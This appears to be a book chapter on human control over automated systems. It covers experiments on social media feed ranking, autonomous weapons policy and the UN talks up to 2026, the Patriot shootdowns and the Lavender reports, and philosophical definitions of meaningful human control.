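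Eric Horvitz later responded to the debate with principles for combining automation and direct manipulation, and illustrated them with a program for scheduling meetings. The feeds that billions of people now use also combine the two, but the companies that own the feeds choose what the automation is for.

### How software narrows a choice

The simplest way to influence a choice is to set a *default*, the option that applies unless the user changes it. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, let people choose between a feed ranked by an algorithm and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The ranked feed was the default, and 76 per cent of the users recruited for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) were using it. Some of them may have preferred it, so we can't tell from this figure alone how much the default influenced them. The effect of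 a default is easier to see in pension plans. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 that when a large American company began enrolling new staff automatically, 86 per cent of them took part, compared with 49 per cent of those hired in the year before, who had to sign up.

*Ranking* influences people's choices through the order in which options appear. In 2007 Bing Pan and colleagues gave students Google results, secretly reversing the order in some cases. The students still favoured links near the top, although these were now the least relevant. All the results were on the page, and the students could click any of them.

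Feeds add *recommendation trained on clicks*. For each post or video, a program estimates how likely this user is to respond to it, and the highest scores go to the top. A simplified score might be:

score = a · P(click) + b · P(share) + c · (expected minutes of viewing)

The company chooses the weights a, b and c, and the program estimates the rest from past behaviour. Wiener's checkers program also scored its options by adding up weighted factors, but it played to win a game with fixed rules. The feed program uses each response from the user as data for the next round, and those data cover only what it has already shown. If someone would enjoy chess videos but has never seen one in the feed, the program has no clicks from which to estimate that interest.

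*Persuasive design* intervenes when a person would otherwise stop or reconsider. B. J. Fogg, a Stanford psychologist, popularised the study of persuasive technology, meaning computer systems designed to change people's attitudes or behaviour. A video service that starts the next episode after a countdown works like level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, in which the computer acts unless the person vetoes in time. An endless feed removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might have decided to do something else. People can still leave in both cases, but they now have to decide to stop rather than decide to continue.

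### One film out of ten thousand

Suppose a streaming service has 10,000 films. A viewer would be happy to watch 200 of them, half comedies and half documentaries. Lately she has come home tired and mostly opened comedies. The service ranks films by how long it expects her to watch and shows her the top ten, which are all comedies. She reads the descriptions and picks one. Several parties have settled part of the outcome:

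| Party | What it settled |
|---|---|
| The company | Which 10,000 films to offer, what to rank them by and how many to show |
| The viewer and other customers, through past clicks | The data behind the predictions |
| The ranking program | Which ten films appeared |
| The viewer, this evening | Which of the ten to watch |

The program ruled out 9,990 films and the viewer ruled out nine, but this comparison exaggerates the program's influence because she would never have watched most of the 9,990. A more useful test is what would have changed the result. If she had judged the ten differently, she would have watched another comedy or nothing. If the company had ranked films by how glad people were a week later to have seen them, the list might have included documentaries, and she might have chosen one. The company's aim and her own past clicks therefore largely determined that she would watch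 a comedy, and she chose which one.

The viewer has a real choice, so her oversight is more than nominal. She can also search for a documentary, but only if she thinks of it. Like the operator in Licklider's scheme, she can reject a bad suggestion more easily than she can notice that a good one is missing.

### The 2020 election experiments

How much this matters depends on how much the selection changes what people think and do. During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on experiments that altered the feeds of consenting users. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that these users spent less time on the two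 platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the researchers found no significant change in polarization, knowledge of the news or turnout.

Another experiment removed reshared posts, which cut the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2 to 2.5 per cent, again without a detectable effect on polarization. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the "echo chamber" theory on 23,377 Facebook users. They moved posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning further down the feed, which cut such posts from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent of what people saw. None of the eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably.

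These null results are strong evidence against large, quick effects, but there are reasons not to conclude more from them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election, partly to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. The ranked feed used for comparison therefore changed during the chronological-feed experiment. Using other data, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent at that time, but they could not tell exactly how much of the fall the emergency changes caused. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed to assess its independence, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda.

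### Experiments without the platforms' help

Researchers have since found ways to alter feeds without a company's permission. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them at random places for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

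The participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them about two degrees warmer than the control group, and seeing more made them about two degrees cooler. In an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), the researchers compared each shift to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. Two degrees is a small change, and the study did not establish how long it lasted. The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, and about 74 per cent of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University. Reordering the posts changed participants' feelings while leaving them free to read and like whatever they chose.

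Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking in 2023, before that study. They paid 4,965 users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on several current issues. For instance, 25 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who did not switch. Across all questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change.

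Switching the ranking off did not reverse these effects. People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept much the same opinions as those who stayed. A likely reason is that some people had begun following conservative activists whom the ranked feed promoted, and the chronological feed kept showing them those activists' posts. This could also explain why the 2020 experiment, which only switched ranking off for people who had used it for years, found no political effect. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may simply have reacted differently from people who had not. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but could not rule out differences in personality.

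The largest of these independent experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran for six months and assigned 9,386 people either to the usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. Some of the alternatives favoured posts likely to appeal across party lines, and one added news from a range of credible sources. Averaged over all five, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees, and lowered a broader index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

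The 2020 echo chamber experiment could not have reliably detected an effect that small, since it could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The older null results are therefore compatible with the newer positive ones. Changing a feed for a few weeks or months seems to shift political feelings slightly, if at all, though a shift that is negligible in one person could matter across an electorate.

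### Whether feeds reflect what people want

Defenders of ranked feeds can argue that the feeds mostly reflect users' wishes. People choose their friends and the pages they follow, and when Nyhan and colleagues showed them fewer like-minded posts, they responded to a larger share of those that remained. Even on a chronological feed, 48 per cent of what people saw on Facebook came from like-minded sources, compared with 54 per cent on the ranked one, so much of the slant was already in the networks users had built. The poorer experiences in the six-month experiment also suggest that some people missed what the new rankings had displaced.

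This objection is a good reply to anyone who thinks feeds create people's politics from nothing, but a weaker defence of clicks as a guide to what people want. Stray and colleagues cite research by Smitha Milli and others in which Twitter users felt angry or sad when they read the political tweets that the platform recommended. In the six-month experiment, the alternative rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes, so X's own ranking was not the best available at holding attention. The X users who began following activists after seeing them in the ranked feed did so freely, and a program could treat their new follows as evidence of a preference, but the feed had helped to produce that preference. Experts who work with an AI agent may likewise adopt its preferences.

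### Illich and Winner

Long before ranked feeds, social critics argued that technology can escape its users' control. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Ivan Illich wrote that a good tool is one anybody can use, as much or as little as they like, for a purpose they have chosen. One of his examples was the telephone, because callers decide whom to ring and what to say. He contrasted such tools with a "radical monopoly", in which a technology reshapes its surroundings until people can hardly manage without it. Cars had done this to Los Angeles by making it impractical to walk or cycle.

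In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examined the idea that technology is out of control. He did not think machines had a will of their own. One process he described was "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. This description fits well a company that sets out to please its users but comes to treat clicks as the goal because they are easy to count.

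The experiments support part of this claim. A chronological feed of accounts that the user has picked is fairly close to Illich's telephone. A ranked feed is further away, because the company decides what the ranking is for, and the ranking's effects can outlast a user's decision to switch it off. But X let people leave the ranked feed, and about a quarter of the users in the 2023 experiment had done so before it began, so it is hard to call the feed a radical monopoly. The people who spent more time on TikTok and YouTube when Facebook and Instagram stopped ranking their feeds may resemble Illich's stranded pedestrians, or they may just have found those services more entertaining.

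Users lost some control over what they saw in their feeds, but Meta's managers could still direct them. The company changed its ranking 63 times around one election and, according to employees whom Bagchi and colleagues cite, later withdrew the safeguards for the sake of growth. Users had no say in either decision.

None of these experiments could fully test Illich's argument, which was about whole environments. The researchers changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same, so politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects, partly because it would alter what people gain by posting.

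## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control, 2009 to 2026

Armed forces also use software to select options, including targets, for people to choose from. The phrase "human in the loop" moved from engineering into politics when militaries began planning for drones that could choose targets themselves.

### The Air Force plan of 2009

The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) expected people to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Aircraft would make combat decisions within legal and policy limits, while people monitored and could override them. It added that political and military leaders would first have to settle the legal and ethical questions.

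The attraction was speed. The plan predicted that aircraft needing little or no human input would "greatly shorten decision time", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Wiener had described the speed of machines as a threat to human control, but a commander facing a fast enemy may see it as an advantage.

Moving people "on the loop" can refer to flying a drone or to firing its missiles, which are separate tasks. A pilot who supervises ten drones that fly themselves but must approve each strike is on the loop for flying and in the loop for firing. Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's work on remotely piloted aircraft, wanted this combination for small drones. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, he said that the service could not go on using a pilot to fly each aircraft by hand, but that a human would still decide on airstrikes.

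### A classification and a directive, 2012

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which sorted robotic weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop when the weapon selects targets and uses force.

The report called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", which it defined to include both weapons with a human out of the loop and weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision was so limited that they were effectively out of the loop. A government therefore could not avoid the ban just by having someone watch a screen. But somebody would have to judge how much supervision was enough, and the three classes provided no measure of that.

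Within days, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the first public policy of any country on such weapons. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Campaigners disagreed about what the Pentagon's directive meant. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2013) describes it as requiring a human in the loop for now. ICRAC, a group of researchers who oppose autonomous weapons, describes it in *The rational approach to the inhumanity of automating death by machines* as permission to develop them. ICRAC's reading has proved more accurate. The directive banned no class of weapon, but it required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before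 use. It exempted some weapons from this review, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The Pentagon kept the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it revised the directive in January 2023.

### Judgment or control

In 2013, Article 36, a British campaign group, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. This sounds much like the Pentagon's standard, but the difference is clearest when conditions change after a person has made the decision.

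Suppose a commander sends a drone to spend the next six hours searching a valley for enemy radar vehicles and destroying any it finds. At noon she checks that there are no civilians in the valley. At four o'clock the drone finds a radar vehicle, but a family has stopped beside it to repair their car. The drone recognises the vehicle correctly and attacks.

The commander exercised judgement over the target, the place and the time. American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that their standard required human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. They also said that no fixed level of judgement suits every context. On that view, her decision at noon could be enough, and the Pentagon decides whether it was.

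If the standard is control over each attack, she needs to know enough about the attack at four o'clock. Someone could look at the valley again before the drone fires. Or she could limit the drone to a small area and twenty minutes, so that what she knew at noon would probably still be true when it attacked. Meaningful human control is possible without a person pressing a button for every shot, although accounts differ on how much more it requires.

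The practical disagreement is therefore largely about how far in advance a person can make a decision and have it still count as human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN talks asked governments whether people could exercise judgement and control "in a more indirect manner", before the system selects and engages a target. A government that answers yes without setting limits on time and area has accepted something close to the Pentagon's standard, whichever phrase it uses.

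### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Even a human decision made moments before firing may add little protection. During the invasion of Iraq, crews of American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

A Patriot battery can run in two modes. In one, the computer recommends a launch and waits for approval, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In the other, it fires unless someone stops it, which is level 6. The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, wrote that operators in the automatic mode had about ten seconds to veto a launch.

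On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

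After that accident, commanders kept launchers on standby to prevent another. On 2 April, a battery's radar picked up what looked like a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped to draft Directive 3000.09, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were. There was no missile, and the Patriots hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Keeping the launchers on standby let people control when they were made ready, but the officer did not realise that making them ready would also fire them.

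The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks, all of which Patriots engaged. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If a computer mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong about four times in five. The real system made far fewer mistakes than that, but training people to trust it was still dangerous because friendly flights so greatly outnumbered missiles.

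The crews could not safely have waited in every case. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. A crew with one minute to decide needs a second source of evidence that it can check within that time. The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for some of its communications equipment.

### Lavender

Patriot crews had little time to decide because missiles arrive quickly. Israeli officers reportedly spent even less time on each target from a system called Lavender, although the people on its list were not about to attack within seconds.

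In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, the Hebrew news site *Local Call* and *The Guardian* published the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The officers said that a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled those of known militants, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Some described spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One said he added nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and knew that about 10 per cent were wrong.

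At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If a tenth were wrong, the list would contain about 3,700 mistakes. An officer who checked only whether each target was male would catch the women listed by mistake but none of the men, so oversight would be nominal for nearly all the targets.

The Israeli army denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it was lawful.

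The officers' accounts agree on important points, but they are anonymous and outsiders have not been able to check them against the army's records. The army's reply describes what its rules require, which does not establish how long analysts spent in practice. Records of how long each review took and how many mistaken names the reviewers rejected would be much better evidence than the officers' accounts or the army's reply.

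A better check would have addressed only part of the criticism. The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war, commanders permitted strikes on junior militants even when they expected up to 15 or 20 civilians to die. The army disputed their account of its policy. If the officers were right, people had made that decision deliberately, and a reviewer who correctly identified every militant would still have approved those strikes.

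### Whether a person must decide

Many opponents of autonomous weapons think it would be wrong for a machine to decide to kill someone even if it chose correctly. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, argued in 2013 that machines should not have power over life and death because they have neither morality nor mortality. The argument is roughly that killing a person is justified only if someone has weighed the reasons against it. On this view, a machine that matches data to a target profile does not understand what it means to take a life, so no one has considered whether its victim should die, which is an affront to human dignity.

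One objection to the dignity argument is that soldiers have long killed people they never considered individually. An artillery crew shelling a position doesn't know who is there. Defenders of the argument can answer that the crew or its commander at least decided to attack that place at that time. This is reasonable, but it means the argument supports a human decision about each attack, not about each victim. The argument also counts against careless human approval. If an officer authorises a killing after 20 seconds and checks only the target's sex, nobody has weighed the reasons then either.

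Another argument is that there may be no one to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon kills civilians. The philosopher Robert Sparrow pointed out in 2007 that the programmer may not have intended the deaths, the commander may not have been able to foresee them, and punishing the machine makes no sense. One reply is that a commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will do is responsible for taking that risk. This reply works when the commander knew about the risk, but less well when the manufacturer's tests had suggested that the weapon was safe.

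The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case that machines could do better than soldiers. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, published in 2006, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted mistreating them. A robot feels no fear or desire for revenge, and because it does not have to protect its own life, it can wait to shoot until it is surer of its target. At the UN in September 2026, Russia's delegate also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

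Arkin's figures show that soldiers often fall short of the law, but not that machines would do better. A robot has to tell a fighter from a farmer carrying a tool, and a lack of anger does not help with that. Robots' mistakes may also be more correlated than soldiers' mistakes. If one soldier misreads a gesture, others may read it correctly, but a thousand drones running the same software may all misread it.

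Suppose nevertheless that soldiers wrongly kill people in 50 of every 1,000 strikes and a machine does so in 25. Anyone who insists on a human decision for the sake of dignity then has to accept 25 more wrongful strikes in every 1,000. That is a serious harm, and telling the extra victims' families that at least a person made the decision would be an unconvincing justification.

An army could often avoid this choice, though, by requiring the soldier and the machine to agree. The soldier orders the strike, and the machine can block it but cannot start one. If the machine blocks half of the soldiers' 50 mistakes, 25 remain, the same number as with the machine alone, and a person has still decided on every attack. Arkin himself has proposed software that stops a robot from firing unlawfully. The arrangement fails when there is no time to ask a person or when the enemy jams the radio link to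 the drone, which are the cases where armies have the strongest reasons to want autonomy. In missile defence the intended target is usually a missile, so the dignity argument has less force, although the Patriot crews' mistakes show that the actual target may be an aircraft with people in it.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

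The United States and Russia have argued that existing law is enough, ThePrint reported in March 2026. The law of war already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid excessive harm to civilians. Supporters of new rules reply that this law puts duties on states and individuals, not machines, and may leave nobody accountable when a machine makes the choice.

By December 2025, the *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft of possible rules from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combined the Pentagon's term, "judgement", with Article 36's, "control", and let the amount of each depend on the situation. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch focused less on the phrase than on prohibition. It wanted an explicit ban on weapons that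 inherently lack such control, and another on autonomous weapons that target people.

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a report by consensus. It calls for control and human judgement to ensure that users obey the law. The weapons it covers are, in essence, combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

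In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that this description leaves important questions open. In a military network, one sensor may detect a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it and a third device may fire. All three may change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which parts make up the weapon. The description also depends on what a system can do, so it may cover equipment that merely could contribute to an autonomous attack.

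In another respect, the description is narrow. It probably excludes an arrangement in which a program lists targets, an officer approves each name and a pilot drops the bomb, because people have intervened. Rules based on this description might not restrict the practice that the Israeli officers described, however little time each approval took.

The governments agreed on the wording but disagreed about what it meant. Turkey's delegate told the United Nations meeting that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Austria said humans must always remain in control, and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

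That November, a conference in Geneva had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiations on new rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to make it binding, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

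Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but admitted that the glass might be half empty. Campaigners called it a delay. Both descriptions are fair, since the countries now have an agreed text to work from but no duty to turn it into law. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. This would avoid the veto, but the countries that make the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

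### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While diplomats argued about a treaty, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to set a limit by contract. In 2025 it signed an agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, that ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop both restrictions.

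Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He did not argue that a machine must never decide to kill, so his objection, unlike Heyns's, would disappear if the models became reliable.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. There is a serious argument for that refusal, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and an army cannot easily plan operations around software whose maker may object to a mission.

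On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

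OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. The terms it published allow all lawful uses, but bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". They cite Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate levels of human judgment rather than human control. The clause therefore adds little to what the Pentagon had already forbidden itself, and the Pentagon can revise the directive.

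## Definitions of meaningful human control, 2013 to 2026

A contract or treaty can require human control without stating what counts as control. Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers and engineers have proposed conditions that such control must meet, first for weapons and later for cars, hospitals and public offices. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) write that many governments quickly took to the phrase "meaningful human control" because it was easy to understand, left room for some autonomy in weapons, and spared diplomats from defining "autonomous". They add that the phrase's precise meaning is still an open question.

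The definitions are easier to compare when applied to a single case. In a hypothetical benefits office, a scoring model reads each claim, estimates the chance that it is ineligible, and drafts a decision to pay or refuse it. No decision takes effect until a clerk signs it, so a human is in the loop. She signs 400 a day, which gives her 72 seconds for each if she works eight hours without a break. She sees the score and the draft letter, and she may change any decision. She can open the full file with one click, but reading one properly takes 12 minutes, so she could read only 40 a day.

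One claimant is an office cleaner whose hours change every week. The model learned from old cases in which people with irregular earnings often had undeclared work, so it gives him a high score and drafts a refusal. The clerk signs it, although payslips deep in the file show that the cleaner declared everything and qualifies.

### Information, action and accountability

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) called for meaningful human control over individual attacks and listed three minimum requirements:

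- **Information:** the operator and the planners have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon.
- **Action:** a human operator starts the attack by a positive action.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

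If the definition is applied to a benefit decision instead of an attack, the clerk takes the required action 400 times a day, and her signature makes her accountable, at least on paper. She lacks the required information, because she can't tell from a score why the model recommends refusing the cleaner. Article 36 (2015) later said that control must be more than a person pressing a button "when instructed by a computer", which is close to what the clerk does.

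Others soon dropped the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, pointed out in 2014 that the shortened phrase could mean control over a whole weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. The director of the benefits office can switch the model off whenever she likes, so she controls the system in one sense, but nobody controls what happens to the cleaner.

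*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) compared the early definitions with the ways armed forces already used weapons. It describes a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but without meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre also thought some campaigners asked for too much. ICRAC had wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of calling off the attack. They replied that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and have also used weapons they could not call back, such as thrown rocks.

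Their own definition has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. The design and testing of the weapon, and the training of its operators, ensure effective control over its use.

This definition allows a weapon to fire without a human act for every shot. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that could automatically fire at incoming missiles, and Horowitz and Scharre counted these as under control because people decided when to activate them, set their rules and could switch them off. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see also has control, even though all the information comes from sensors and computers, because the pilot understands the missile and judges whether to fire it.

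The benefits office could fairly compare its clerk to that pilot if it had tested the model and taught her when its scores mislead. Without that knowledge, she is closer to the person watching the light bulb. If she knew that irregular pay causes false alarms, for example, she could spend 12 minutes on the cleaner's claim and much less on simpler ones.

### Guidance control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts with the more basic question of what makes anyone responsible for anything. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can be responsible for their actions if earlier causes, such as genes and upbringing, explain what they do. Compatibilists think they can. Two compatibilists, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action when they have *guidance control* over it.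 They set two conditions for guidance control, both concerning the "mechanism", meaning the process in a person that leads to the action.

The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that in a wide enough range of situations, including ones that have not occurred, a person acting from it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and would then do so. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and agree that she ought to go out, but be unable to. Her phobia would keep her indoors even if the reasons for going were much stronger, so she is not to blame for staying.

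The mechanism must also be the person's own. People have to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them morally for those effects. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. By contrast, a person who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin has made the coin part of how she decides, so she is responsible for the result.

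Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the decision-making mechanism to include machines. When an office uses a model and a clerk to decide claims, the mechanism consists of the model, the clerk, and the rules and quotas they work under. They turned responsiveness to reasons into a condition called *tracking*, and ownership into one called *tracing*.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. "Responds" has an exact sense here, from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

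Suppose you are watching Roger Federer, a point or two from winning the Wimbledon final. You leave to make coffee, come back, see him serve for the match and switch off, sure that he has won. In fact rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, which he also won. Later he wins this year's as well. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know that he had won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost. For Nozick, knowledge of a fact P requires that:

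- if P were true, you would believe it;
- if P were false, you would not believe it.

The same two conditions define tracking, with a machine's response in place of your belief. They explain why a good record doesn't prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers, but most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and the program was using the snow to identify them, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

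In the benefits office, irregular pay has the same role as the snow. The cleaner's payslips show that he declared all his income, but the model drafts a refusal, just as it would have if they had shown undeclared income. It therefore tracks irregular pay instead of eligibility. The clerk is part of the system and could notice the difference, but with 72 seconds per case she would sign the refusal either way. The office fails the tracking condition for claimants like him, even if nearly all of its other decisions are correct.

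Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that many AI systems work with probabilities, so they do not require perfect reliability. They leave a reasonable threshold to be set for each use.

### Tracing and the responsibility gap

A drunk driver may be in no state to control her car when she hits someone. She is still responsible, because she chose to drink when she knew that she would be driving. Philosophers say that her responsibility "traces" back to that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea from one person at two times to the many people who design, program, deploy and operate a machine. At least one of them must be in a position to understand two things:

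- what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
- that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Each meets only one requirement. If the weapon then kills the wrong people, there is a *responsibility gap*, where a system does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons describes such a gap.

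The benefits office could have such a gap too. The model's developers know it misjudges people with irregular pay but assume a clerk will catch the mistakes. The clerk knows she is responsible for each refusal but believes the scores are reliable. Her signature has not closed the gap and may have helped create it, because the developers would have been more careful if they had not counted on her.

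Now suppose the director knows about the flaw, understands that claimants may hold her to account, and sets the quota at 400 anyway. The tracing condition is met because the refusal traces back to her, but the cleaner still loses his benefit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing does more than identify someone to blame after an accident. They argue that people who understand a system and expect to answer for it can act early to prevent harm, but such people can also choose not to, as the director does here.

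### Control without an operator

Neither condition requires an operator. A government might pay a fixed monthly allowance for every child under 16 living in the country, using a program that reads the population register and sends the money. If a family moved abroad, its payments would stop. If parliament raised the age limit to 18, an official would change one setting. She understands the program, checks its results every month and sends disputed custody cases to her staff because she knows the program can't handle them. She also accepts that parents may hold her to account for mistakes. The program can meet both conditions even though nobody approves or watches the individual payments, whereas the office with a signature on every decision does not meet them.

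Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the conditions necessary, so they leave open whether meaningful control requires something more. But they explicitly deny that it always requires a person close to the action in time or space. A system may track the reasons of designers or legislators instead of an operator's. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise describes indirect control of a machine through a chain of such people.

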